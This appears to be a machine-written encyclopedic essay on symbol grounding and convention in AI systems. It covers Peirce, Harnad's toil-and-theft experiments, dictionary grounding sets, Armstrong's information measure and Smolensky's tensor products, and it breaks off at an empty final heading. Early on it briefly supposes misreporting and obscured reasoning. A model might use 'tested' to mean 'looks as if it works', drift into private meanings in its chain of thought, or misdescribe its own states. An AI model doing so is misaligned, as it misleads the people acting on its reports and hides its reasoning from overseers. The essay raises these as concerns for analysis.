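# Symbol grounding and whether conventional symbols can emerge in the top-level behaviour of an AI system

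## What it means for a learning system to use symbols

The symbol grounding problem is how a word or other symbol comes to be about something in the world for the system that uses it, and not only for the people observing that system. Philosophers and AI researchers began arguing about it when AI programs mostly followed hand-written rules. It takes a different form now that most AI systems learn, because the learning works on numbers that do not individually stand for the things words stand for. If such a system receives a photograph of a fire engine with a question about its colour, and writes "red", the question is whether it means red.

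Saying that a learning system uses symbols can mean that a word is about something for the system itself. *Grounding* is the name for whatever would make this so. It can also mean that the system uses the word as people do, which is a matter of *convention*. A paint catalogue uses the word "red" conventionally, but the word isn't about anything for the catalogue. A robot that sorts tomatoes and prints "zot" for each red one arguably has a grounded symbol, but no English speaker would understand it. The answer also depends on the level at which we look for the symbol. There may be a pattern of activity inside a network that goes with red things, or a word on the screen, and a system could have either without the other.

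### Signs, symbols and conventions

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted signs by what connects them with their objects. *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this division from 1867 through his later work. An icon shares a quality with its object, as a portrait or a red sample card in a paint shop does. An index has a factual connection with its object, often a causal one, as smoke has with fire or a weathercock with the wind. Only a convention, habit or rule connects a symbol with its object. The word "red" does not resemble the colour, and French speakers use "rouge" instead. Peirce later thought that pure icons and indices hardly exist, and that one sign can have iconic, indexical and symbolic features.

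The mixing of index and symbol matters for machines. A unit in a network that becomes active whenever red light reaches the camera is an index of red, and the word the network prints might be only the last effect in the same causal chain. Calling the word a symbol implies that a rule of use also connects it with red things, and that somebody is following the rule. Peirce also held that a sign signifies only when someone or something interprets it. In the fire engine case, it is not obvious whether the system interprets the word or only the reader does.

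Early AI had a definition of symbols that didn't mention anyone who interprets them. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon described a physical symbol system. It contains symbols, which are physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Any symbol may designate any expression. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system would prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general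 intelligence. They offered this as an empirical claim that might be false.

If the "necessary" half is right, an intelligent neural network must contain symbols, which is one reason to look for them. But the definition doesn't require anyone else to use those symbols in the same way, so a machine could satisfy it even if its token "red" designated Tuesdays.

Harnad starts from a similar definition in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Drawing on the classical literature, he describes a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine purely by their shape. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable. Harnad sees a problem in this last requirement, because the rules don't depend on the interpretation, which is supplied by the person reading the output. He therefore asks how the interpretation could be intrinsic to the system "rather than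 just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

His illustration is someone trying to learn Chinese with nothing but a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so looking a word up only leads to more looking up. For a person learning Chinese as a second language, Harnad thinks this difficult. Codebreakers do manage something like it with ancient scripts, but they bring a first language and a knowledge of the world to the job. For a person learning a first language he thinks it impossible, and a purely symbolic program is in roughly that person's position. Defenders of symbolic AI answered that the symbols get their meaning once the system connects with the world "in the right way". Harnad's complaint is that finding the right way is very nearly the whole problem of cognition. (His own proposal roots elementary words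 in categories that the system learns through its senses.)

*Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also treats the problem as a practical one about learning. It gives the example of an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an undeciphered ancient script. The text still has its patterns, and its entropy, the technical measure of information, is the same as when people could read it. But it is useless until someone finds the further information that connects the signs to things. If this is right, the question for a learning system is what further information it needs and whether its training supplies it.

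Grounding alone doesn't make a word public. The tomato robot's symbols could be fully grounded and it could still print "zot", because it lacks a convention. Most philosophers who discuss conventions start from David Lewis's 1969 book, which begins with coordination problems, recurring situations in which people benefit from fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in full. Put plainly, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also want the last person to follow it if all the others do, and there must be an incompatible regularity about which they would all have felt the same had it caught on. All of this must be common knowledge in the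 group, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In short, a convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, where a different one would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the stock example.

The definition is hard to apply literally to machines because it relies on expectations and preferences, and it is unclear what would count as a language model having them. Ruth Millikan's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a radical alternative, has much weaker requirements. She defines a convention as a pattern that a population reproduces largely because there is a precedent for it, without anyone having to reason about it. A model that calls red things "red" because people did so in its training text comes close to meeting that standard, whether or not it expects anything of its readers.

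### Numbers below, words on top

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. The input is also a set of numbers. Each unit adds up the values it receives, scaled by the weights, and passes on a result, called its activation. To train the network, a program runs an example through it and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats this many times with further examples. People call this level *subsymbolic*, meaning that no step in training depends on what a weight stands for, and that a single weight usually stands for nothing that has a name.

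A system's *top-level behaviour* is what the whole system says and does, including the steps of reasoning it writes out, as opposed to the numerical operations that produce this behaviour. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network's final activations determine a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

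In 1990 Harnad denied that networks were symbol systems, because their patterns could not be taken apart and recombined under a systematic syntax. That position is now harder to defend on behavioural evidence alone. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that subsymbolic networks now produce the behaviours that researchers used to cite as evidence for symbols in the human mind. The paper allows that symbols may still help describe the problem a mind solves, even if they don't describe the steps by which it solves it. Networks produce these behaviours only after training on data generated by symbol users, which seems an important qualification to any claim that the symbols originated in the networks.

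Training usually goes through several stages, and they put quite different pressures on words.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of human text. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a person wrote "the fire engine was red" and the model gave "red" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. So pretraining rewards agreement with human usage, and a model that used "red" in its own way would get a higher loss each time the word occurred. Pretraining does not reward truth as such, because where people write falsehoods, the model gets a lower loss by predicting them.

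Supervised fine-tuning ordinarily keeps the same loss and changes the text. The model now learns to reproduce a much smaller set of example answers, often with the reasoning spelled out, so its use of words moves towards that of whoever wrote them. Sometimes the writer is a person, and sometimes it is another model, whose verbal habits the trained model also picks up.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a problem, without a reference text to match. A checker scores the result of each attempt, such as whether the final number is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the unsuccessful ones less so, token by token, in proportion to how far each score lies above or below the average. A reasoning model writes a *chain of thought* before its final answer, and in the plain form of this method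 the checker does not score that text. A chain of thought in which "red" meant "this case is finished" would therefore earn the same reward as one in ordinary English, provided the answer was right. The word keeps its ordinary meaning, at least at first, because developers generally start from a pretrained model, which already writes as people write, and often add a penalty for moving too far from it.

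### Where the symbol is, and how ordinary it has to be

The term "top-level symbol" can refer to a pattern in a coarse description of the network, a word the system addresses to someone else, or a word it uses in its own written reasoning. An argument about one of these may not apply to the others.

A coarse description of a neural network sets aside the individual weights and describes the network's activity in larger units. Some of those units may behave like symbols, with perhaps one pattern for red, one for round, and a regular way of combining them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents evidence that such structure can arise through learning in networks that were not given symbols. Networks also deviate from exact symbol structures, and the paper leaves open whether the deviations are noise or are useful to the network. The researcher supplies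 the name "red", and we can ask whether it fits the pattern. Only the name is conventional, because the patterns have no community of users who could have agreed on them.

Lewis's account of meaning applies most closely to words addressed to others. He analysed meaning through signalling games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. A model that answers "red" has a receiver, who will be misled if the model uses the word differently than they do.

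It is less clear who the receiver is when the words are part of written reasoning. People may read a chain of thought, but the reader on whom the answer depends is the model itself, a few steps later. Most philosophers have assumed that a convention needs more than one party. Andrei Marmor argues that coordination problems come from ignorance of what others do, and that nobody is ignorant in that way of their own past conduct. *Convention for One* (2026) replies that people forget. Kate, who sometimes takes a pill in the middle of the night, tips the bottle over so that she will know in the morning that she has taken it. Matthew writes "CER" on his shopping list for cereal. Either could have picked another sign, and in each case an earlier self is the sender and a later self the receiver. Lewis briefly considered a convention among the "time-slices of the same man", though he apparently did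 not regard it as literally a convention.

The reply fits language models rather well. In the usual design, what a later step gets from earlier ones depends entirely on the text so far, so the model does rely on its own notes. *Convention for One* predicts that private conventions will generally be less stable than group conventions, because only one party has to change. Private conventions also differ in how easily an outsider can interpret them. A stranger could probably guess the meaning of Matthew's "CER", which grew out of English, but would learn nothing from Kate's bottle. A chain of thought could fall anywhere between the two.

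A machine's usage need not match human usage exactly, since human speakers do not match one another. Lewis came to allow exceptions to conventions, and he described how to measure how conventional a regularity is by how far a population satisfies the clauses of his definition. A workable standard for machines is that their symbols be *approximately conventional*, meaning that a competent speaker who takes a symbol in its ordinary sense is rarely misled. A system that calls a reddish-orange scarf red easily meets this standard. But whether speakers are "rarely" misled depends on which uses are counted. Suppose a system uses "tested" in the ordinary way in conversation, but uses it in software reports to mean "looks as if it would work". Nearly all its uses of the word might be correct, yet it would still mislead the readers who depend on the word most. It seems better to count the uses that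 someone will act on.

"Misled" here has to mean misled about the sense of the word. A system that falsely reports a red light has still used "red" in the ordinary way, and the lie works only because it has. A system could therefore use a word conventionally without using it honestly, or the reverse. Critics have made a related point against Lewis's theory of language, which rests on a convention of truthfulness and trust. They doubt that people keep any such convention, because deception is a normal part of talk.

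The concern about learning systems is that a powerful and adaptive learner will use symbols in whatever way helps it achieve the result its training rewards, and will keep to human usage only as far as that helps too. A more capable learner may find more ways to depart from ordinary meaning without lowering its score.

Whether a system uses symbols conventionally determines whether people can take its words in their ordinary sense. An engineer who reads "all tests passed", or a doctor who reads "benign", acts on the usual meaning and mostly has no other meaning to go by, but somebody can at least rerun the tests or look at the scan again. The reader has much less to check the words against when a model describes its own states, as in "I am not sure" or "I did not look at the answer key". If the model used "sure" in a private sense, this could go unnoticed for a long time.

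## The view that symbols must be grounded in perception

A reader who has only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary needs at least a few characters that connect to something other than more characters. Harnad's solution is to make that connection through the senses. A system learns to recognise kinds of things, attaches names to the kinds it can recognise, and can then learn further words from someone's explanations.

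### From horses to zebras

Harnad (1992), in *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition*, starts from the ability to tell things apart. To judge whether two views are the same, and how alike they are, a robot needs only *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. It can lay one copy over another and measure the mismatch. A robot with only this ability might tell two horses apart without being able to recognise either as a horse.

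To name something a horse, the robot has to respond in the same way to every horse, at any distance and from any side. Icons don't allow this, because each one belongs to a single view. The robot needs a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that horses share and that distinguish them from things they could be confused with. Harnad thinks evolution has supplied some detectors for such features, and that a learner acquires others by trial and error, with feedback when it gets a case wrong. He considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning these features. Which features are good enough depends on the alternatives the learner has met, so one that has met only horses and hens can tell them apart by counting legs.

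The robot gets its first symbols only when it attaches arbitrary names to its categorical representations. Harnad calls these names elementary symbols. Strings of them form *symbolic representations*, which describe what belongs to which category.

Suppose the robot can recognise and name horses and stripes. It has never seen a zebra, but someone gives it the string "zebra = horse & stripes". When it first sees a zebra, its horse and stripes detectors both respond, so it can call the animal "zebra" without further trial and error. The new word inherits its grounding from the two old ones and can be used in further definitions. The robot also needs words like "and", "or", "some" and "all", which Harnad suspects have to be built in.

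Philosophers object that a zebra is not a striped horse, and that a horse with painted stripes would pass this test. Harnad answers that categories are provisional. A description that sorts every case the learner has met can ground a word until the learner meets a painted horse and revises the description. He doesn't insist that "horse" is one of the elementary words, only that some words must be.

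In 1990 Harnad called the result of his scheme a "dedicated" symbol system, because its symbols are tied from the start to particular categories. Many symbolic AI researchers pictured a self-contained reasoning program that manipulates symbols, with cameras and motors plugged into it, but Harnad expects no such module. Swapping the tokens "horse" and "teapot" everywhere in a purely formal system would change nothing, but in Harnad's robot it would detach each name from its detector, and the robot would start calling teapots horses. How the robot can use "horse" therefore depends on what horses look like as well as on grammar.

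Names can also influence perception. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin trained small networks to reproduce eight lines of increasing length, then to label the four shorter ones "short" and the four longer ones "long". After the labelling, the networks' internal patterns had moved closer together for lines with the same label and further apart for lines with different labels. This happened with all six ways of coding the lines. People show a similar effect, *categorical perception*, when a step from red to orange looks bigger than an equal physical step within red. Harnad thinks such changes in spacing may produce the compact units that names attach to, though he presents the result as a toy case that may not scale up.

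### Learning by toil and by theft

Harnad calls learning a category by trial and error "sensorimotor toil". He calls learning it from a description "symbolic theft", because the learner takes over the results of someone else's toil. *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* (Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, 2000) tests whether a network that learns a word from a description can then apply it to things it sees.

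They trained ten small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had a "retina" of 49 input units and six more for words, one per word. These fed five hidden units, which fed an output layer arranged like the input. The images were circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, 64 of each, in eight sizes and eight positions.

In the first 10,000 passes through the images, a network learned to respond to each image with the largest example of its shape, so that any circle produced the big circle. Over the next 2,000 passes it also learned to produce the shape's name. For the last 1,000 passes it received no images, only pairs of words such as "circle" with "symmetric" or "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and learned to repeat both. The researchers then tested for what they call grounding transfer by showing the network images without any words. It had never received an image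 together with "symmetric", so if it produced that word for a circle, the earlier training on the name "circle" had presumably made the connection.

The networks gave the right shape name 97% of the time and chose correctly between "symmetric" and "asymmetric" 92% of the time. Eight of the ten got the new words right for at least half the images of every shape. Control networks, which had skipped the stage with the shape names, got the shape names right 15% of the time and the new words 63% of the time, and three of the ten passed the same test on the new words. Cangelosi and colleagues think these three did so because they had more or less formed the categories before learning any words. Even before any naming, their internal patterns for circles were close to those for squares, and their patterns for ellipses were close to those for rectangles.

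A further version used Harnad's own example. The networks learned to name horses, turtles, stripes and spots, and then learned from words alone that "horse" with "stripes" makes "zebra" and "turtle" with "spots" makes "sportoise". Afterwards, eight of the ten networks could name pictures of both new animals at least half the time, while none of the ten controls could. The researchers report 83% correct answers against 7% for the controls. The 7% seems inconsistent with their own table, in which six controls named the zebra at least half the time and nine never named the sportoise. Averaging the controls' scores for the two animals gives about 36%. The controls may have favoured the answer "zebra". The comparison still supports grounding transfer, but by a smaller margin than the reported percentages suggest.

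*Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis* (Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, 2002) describes a simulation of 100 foragers among mushrooms, which tested whether theft is an advantage. Foragers should eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the location of any with a dark stalk. If a mushroom has both features, they should do both and come back later. All the foragers learned eating and marking by toil, along with the calls EAT and MARK. Some then learned when to come back by toil, examining the mushrooms, and others learned it by theft, only hearing the two calls. The listeners returned correctly to 55 mushrooms and the examiners to 44. When the two groups competed to reproduce, listeners made up the whole population in under ten generations.

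### How many words need the senses

If learning words from definitions takes so much less effort than learning them from experience, a learner could in principle get most of its vocabulary from definitions. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, worked out how few words the learner would have to know beforehand. They drew each dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from every word in a definition to the word it defines. A grounding set is any set of words that would let someone who knew them learn all the others by looking them up in the right order.

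If a dictionary defines "large" only as "big" and "big" only as "large", a reader who knows neither word cannot learn either from it. A grounding set must therefore contain at least one word from every loop of definitions, of any length. Any set that does so is enough, because the words outside it form no loops, so there is always some unknown word whose definition uses only known ones.

To find a smallest grounding set, the researchers first removed the words that no definition uses, and repeated this until they could remove nothing more. They call the remaining words the Kernel. No known method for finding a smallest set within the Kernel is fast in general, so for the two larger dictionaries they accepted sets that were almost as small as possible.

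| Dictionary | Word meanings analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Between 1% and 2% of the words would thus be enough to define the rest. The figures are rough, because the analysis ignored grammar and function words such as "if" and "of", and kept only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) points out that this last step assumes the first definition is the intended one wherever the word occurs. If a definition of "otter" mentions a river bank, and the dictionary lists the financial meaning of "bank" first, the graph links "otter" to the wrong meaning.

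The numbers are also not evidence that the senses could ground these words. Each dictionary has a vast number of equally small grounding sets, so the method cannot identify the words that people learn from experience. Many of the words in these sets are also not particularly concrete. In the Cambridge dictionary, 314 of the 373 words in such a set come from the Core, a densely interlinked part of the Kernel. Core words are learned young and used often, but on average they are about as abstract as words outside the Kernel. The Core words in the smallest sets are more abstract than Core words picked at random.

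Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, starts from the same picture of language and concludes that a language model trained only on text has no grounding. He argues that grounding works from the bottom up, so a system without any directly grounded words cannot use definitions to ground others. When such a model explains a word, the explanation can ground it for a human reader who already knows the words in the explanation, as a dictionary entry can. By his standard, a grounded machine must match people in dealing with the things its words refer to, as well as in conversation. A model that is given a photograph of a fire engine and writes "red" meets part of this standard, but presumably not all of it, since it only receives images and does nothing with fire engines.

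### Grounding as a matter of degree

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, treats grounding as something to measure. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he proposes that a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x in the world, within a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well within E. He suggests mutual information as a measure:

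I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

Here H(x) is the uncertainty about x, and H(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X.

A later post, *syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat*, applies this to a greenhouse, where x is whether a person is inside. An alarm on the door goes off when the door opens and breaks a circuit. Suppose there is an intruder on half of all nights, which makes H(x) one bit. If every intruder uses the door and nobody else does, the alarm carries the whole bit. If half of the intruders climb in through a window, it carries about 0.31 bits, and if all of them do, it carries none. A heat camera tracks intruders in more environments than the alarm does, though paint on the lens stops it working, and a human guard tracks them in more environments than the camera. Armstrong adds that no computable agent could track x in every possible environment,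 so in this sense no symbol is perfectly grounded.

This lets researchers measure things that Harnad's account leaves vague, such as how well a symbol tracks its object, over what range of conditions, and whether it tracks something else better. The door alarm tracks the state of its circuit more closely than it tracks people, so if it means anything, it probably means "circuit broken". Armstrong also imagines a network trained to tell black cats from white dogs. In training, its output works equally well as a symbol for "cat" and as a symbol for "black", and it makes no sense to ask which it really is, though showing the network a white cat would distinguish the two.

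One reader of Armstrong's first post replied that it does not solve the grounding problem, because starting from variables assumes that somebody has already bridged the gap between experience and symbols. The objection seems partly right. The "one" who predicts x from X is an onlooker, and Harnad wanted meaning that doesn't depend on an onlooker. The rings of a tree would pass Armstrong's test as a symbol for its age if a tree counted as an agent. The test also doesn't require perception, since a variable that tracked the world through written reports would count. It is probably best to read the test as a measure of how reliable a system's symbols are as signs of things, whatever else meaning might require.

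### Abstract words, theories and smuggled meanings

Abstract words are the traditional difficulty for any account that builds meaning from the senses. Good things don't seem to share any look or sound, and Wittgenstein could find no feature shared by all games. Harnad replies that someone building a robot only has to explain what people can do. People sort many things reliably into games and non-games, so they must be using some features, even if they can't say which. Those features might be complicated, such as "either this or that" or "this unless that". Or people might rely on other words that are already grounded. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that "misfortune" could get its meaning from examples, but more likely gets it from a verbal definition.

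The reply works only where people sort cases reliably, and Harnad says the cases they can't agree on may be set aside. That leaves out much of the use of words like "fair" and "harmful". Armstrong's approach partly addresses this by checking whether a word is well defined in a situation before accusing a system of misunderstanding it. "Good" applied to a person is reasonably clear in ordinary life, but it may have no settled meaning in very strange circumstances, for people or machines.

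Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In his view, symbol grounding revives the old doctrine that all concepts come from experience, which he thinks Kant refuted. He argues that most symbols get their meaning from the theories in which they occur. Geneticists used the word "gene" for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of, and its meaning came largely from the role genes played in their theory. A theory restricts the meaning of all its terms together, much as the equations x + y = 5 and x − y = 1 together determine both numbers, though neither equation alone determines either. Some ambiguity in the terms may remain, and observations and experiments reduce it by "tethering" the theory as a whole to the world, so the individual terms need no sensory link of their own.

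If Sloman is right, circular definitions in a dictionary are less of a problem than the grounding-set analysis implies, because a large enough circle would greatly limit what its words could mean. Harnad accepts part of this. He stresses that very few formal systems can be interpreted systematically, and that swapping the meanings of two symbols in one that can usually produces nonsense. But he thinks that even if only one interpretation were coherent, an outsider would still be supplying it. Both think symbols need some connection to the world, but they disagree about whether particular words must be connected to it first. The success of the zebra networks doesn't settle this, because the experimenters gave them no theory to learn.

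Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi object on different grounds. In 2005 they reviewed fifteen years of proposed solutions and set a condition for any solution. A solution must not assume that the system has built-in meanings or gets them from someone who already has them. The system may use its own abilities, including perception and computation. They concluded that no proposal met this condition. Harnad's scheme fails, in their view, because a trainer who corrects a network's mistakes about horses must already know what horses are.

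The toil and theft simulations are open to this charge. Cangelosi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions in their experiment arrived as "a kind of 'Deus ex Machina'", and that in a realistic world they would have to come from somebody who knew the categories. They have a better reply for the toil stage, where the consequences of a mistake can correct the forager. A poisonous mushroom makes a forager ill whether or not anybody has the concept of poison. But even the simulated foragers didn't learn this way, because the program compared their actions and calls with the correct ones.

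For conventional words, though, the condition may be too strict. Nothing about a mushroom makes EAT the right call for it, so a learner can find out which call is right only from others who use it. Children learn words from people who already know what the words mean, and nobody concludes from this that the children's words are meaningless.

### One name, different categories

A system could meet all of Harnad's requirements and still mislead the people who talk to it. Suppose one robot learns "horse" by telling horses from hens and relies on the number of legs, while another learns it by telling horses from cows and relies on the mane. Both robots have a grounded symbol, but only the first will call a cow a horse.

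The difference matters more with theft, because a learner that relies on descriptions also depends on the speaker's categories. The listening foragers did well because the modellers had trained every forager to make the same calls for the same mushrooms. If half of them had learned to call EAT at dark stalks, a listener would often have gone back to the wrong mushroom. Mistakes about mushrooms harm a forager directly, but an unusual use of a word affects a learner only if others respond to it, as Steels's robots do when they have to describe what they see to one another.

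## The view that symbols are approximate descriptions of a network's behaviour

Harnad's robot has a detector for horses, to which the name "horse" can be attached. In many networks, the activity for horses is spread over many units that also take part in the patterns for cows and teapots, so there is no one place to attach the name. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, argued in the 1980s that people can still describe such a network in terms of symbols, but only approximately.

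### Exact laws below, rough rules above

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, starts by distinguishing two ways people think. A beginner in physics works through memorised rules one at a time, using what Smolensky calls the *conscious rule interpreter*. An expert often just sees the answer. Smolensky attributes this to an *intuitive processor*, which also handles perception, fluent speech and nearly all other skilled performance. Traditional AI, including Newell and Simon's physical symbol systems, assumed that experts also follow rules, but unconsciously, and that the symbols in those rules stand for the same concepts people use when they think about the task consciously.

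Smolensky rejects both assumptions. In his account, the intuitive processor is a neural network whose activations follow exact equations and whose knowledge is in its weights. A concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. He concludes that a complete, formal and precise description of the intuitive processor is generally feasible only at the level of the units. A description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate.

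One of Smolensky's examples is a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that turns English verbs into their past tense. An onlooker would describe its behaviour with words like "go" and "went", but its units stand for much finer details of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Children learning English often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed" or "wented", and only later return to "went". If a child had stored the rule "the past tense of go is went", it's unclear why they would lose it. Smolensky's explanation is that the child's connections produce "went" reliably only while the child knows few verbs, most of them irregular. As the child learns regular verbs, strong new connections favour "-ed", and it takes a lot more practice to cancel their effect on "go". On this account, the rule was never stored, and it describes the child's behaviour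 well at some ages and badly at others.

Smolensky compares the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics works well for large objects, and quantum mechanics explains why it does and where it fails. Similarly, he expects rules and symbols to give a good approximation of conscious rule-following but only a rough one of intuition.

Words can still affect what such a network does. Smolensky suggests that a network that had learned enough language could store a verbal rule as a pattern of activity, retrieve it when its condition applied, and carry out the action. With practice, the network's weights would change until it did the task directly, too quickly for the rule to be retrieved. A language model that writes out a rule and then applies it resembles the early stage of this process, except that the rule is also present as text in the model's context.

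Douglas Hofstadter had already described a similar view in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). One of its dialogues concerns an ant colony that can hold a conversation, although no ant understands any of it. The ants follow simple rules, and the colony's symbols are large, shifting teams of ants that trigger one another. The symbols can change one another almost without limit, but the ants' rules stay fixed. Hofstadter thinks people are similar, since we can change our minds about nearly anything but cannot change the laws our neurons obey.

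The same holds for an artificial network, because training changes the weights by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on what they stand for. So if a symbol keeps its meaning during training, that must be because of what the network is trained on.

### How a network can tell cats from dogs in a sentence

If symbols are patterns of activity, combining them is difficult. Adding the patterns together, the obvious way to represent several concepts at once, ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get exactly the same pattern. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*, because the network must somehow bind each word to its position.

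Smolensky's solution was the *tensor product representation*. It treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each of which has a *role*, such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has its own list of numbers. Multiplying every number in a filler's list by every number in its role's list binds the two together and gives a grid of numbers. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

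Suppose, ignoring the verb, that "cats" is f1 = (4, 1), "dogs" is f2 = (2, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Binding "cats" to the subject role puts (4, 1) in the first column of the grid and zeros in the second. Binding "dogs" to the object role puts (2, 3) in the second column and zeros in the first. The sum has columns (4, 1) and (2, 3), whereas "dogs chase cats" would give the same columns in the opposite order.

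Taking the inner product of the grid with the subject role shows which word is the subject. This multiplies the first column by the role's first number and the second column by its second number, then adds the results. With the role (1, 0), this gives 1 × (4, 1) + 0 × (2, 3) = (4, 1), which is exactly "cats".

Now change the object role to (0.6, 0.8), so that the two roles overlap. "Dogs" now adds (1.2, 1.8) to the first column and (1.6, 2.4) to the second. Reading the subject as before returns

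f1 + 0.6·f2 = (4, 1) + (1.2, 1.8) = (5.2, 2.8).

This pattern is still closer to "cats" than to "dogs", so a later stage that picked the nearest word would get the right answer. But the pattern is "cats" with some "dogs" mixed in. It is an approximate symbol because calling it "cats" is nearly right, and the remainder might influence what the network does next.

The mixing in this example comes from how the grid is read. Anyone who knows both roles can read it with (1, −0.75) instead, which gives (5.2, 2.8) − 0.75 × (1.6, 2.4) = (4, 1), exactly "cats". A correction like this exists whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. It doesn't exist if a network stores three roles in two numbers, because the vector for reading one role cleanly would have to be at right angles to both of the others, and in two dimensions only (0, 0) is at right angles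 to two different directions. Reading can still be fairly accurate, but some mixing is unavoidable. Whether a real network has clean symbols therefore depends on how much it packs into its activations and on how its later layers read them.

### Mere implementation, caloric and miracles

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known attack on this programme in 1988. They argued that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* recounts that symbolic models are systematic by construction, because they build both thoughts from the same parts with the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks faced a dilemma. If a network is systematic because it contains symbols and rules that operate on their structure, it merely implements a symbolic system,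 and a psychologist can ignore it much as a programmer ignores transistors. If it contains no such symbols and rules, nothing explains why it should be systematic.

Smolensky rejects the charge that networks merely implement symbolic programs. In his strict sense, a network merely implements a program only if the program gives an exact and complete account of the network's behaviour in terms of concepts. He denies that such an account exists for intuition, and says that if one did, it would be "a genuine defeat" for his approach. The fact that computers can simulate networks does not support his critics, because the symbols in a simulation stand for weights and activations and are not the symbols that traditional theories of thought were about.

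The tensor product is his answer to the other half of the dilemma. Its parts combine in the same way whatever the fillers are, so systematic thought is no accident. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that these parts aren't really there. When somebody writes "cats chase dogs", the word "cats" is on the page, but the grid with columns (5.2, 2.8) and (1.6, 2.4) contains only four numbers, which one could split in many other ways. They argued that the supposed parts explain nothing, because only the whole pattern of activity can cause anything.

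The philosopher Stephen Stich thought Smolensky had conceded too little. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, he compares symbols to caloric, the invisible fluid that Lavoisier believed caused heat. The caloric theory was serious and made increasingly accurate predictions. Then the kinetic theory explained heat better as the motion of molecules, and since it had no place for caloric, people concluded that caloric did not exist. Stich thinks that if the exact laws of thought are about units and weights, we should conclude that mental symbols do not exist either.

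Stich admits that the objects a theory describes may exist even if the theory fails. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concluded that there are no planets. But Stich thinks the new theory contains nothing that could be the old symbols under another description. In a symbolic model, changing your mind about a claim means adding a "not" to one structure. Retraining a network shifts weights everywhere, and he doubts that any identifiable group of units stands for the claim both before and after.

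Smolensky partly anticipates this in the target article. Another commentator, Gregory Stone, quotes a passage where Smolensky writes that successful lower-level theories generally enrich higher-level ones instead of replacing them, and explain where the higher-level ones succeed and fail. That seems a fair description of classical mechanics, though it doesn't show that symbols are more like planets than like caloric. Stich's case rests on the empirical guess that nobody will find parts of a network's activity that play the role of symbols and can change separately. Fodor and McLaughlin's reply also suggests a test, because editing one of these parts shouldn't have an orderly effect if the parts aren't real.

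Another critic asked why the levels should agree at all, since training adjusts weights to reduce errors. It would be "something of a miracle" if the resulting network obeyed laws stated in terms of concepts, unless somebody had built it to do so. Smolensky's general answer is that a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and that the outcome can look like obedience to hard rules. He thinks research must find out when and why this happens. In 1988 he had very few results, and he thought a substantial test of the approach was at least a decade away.

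### Symbol-like mechanisms inside language models

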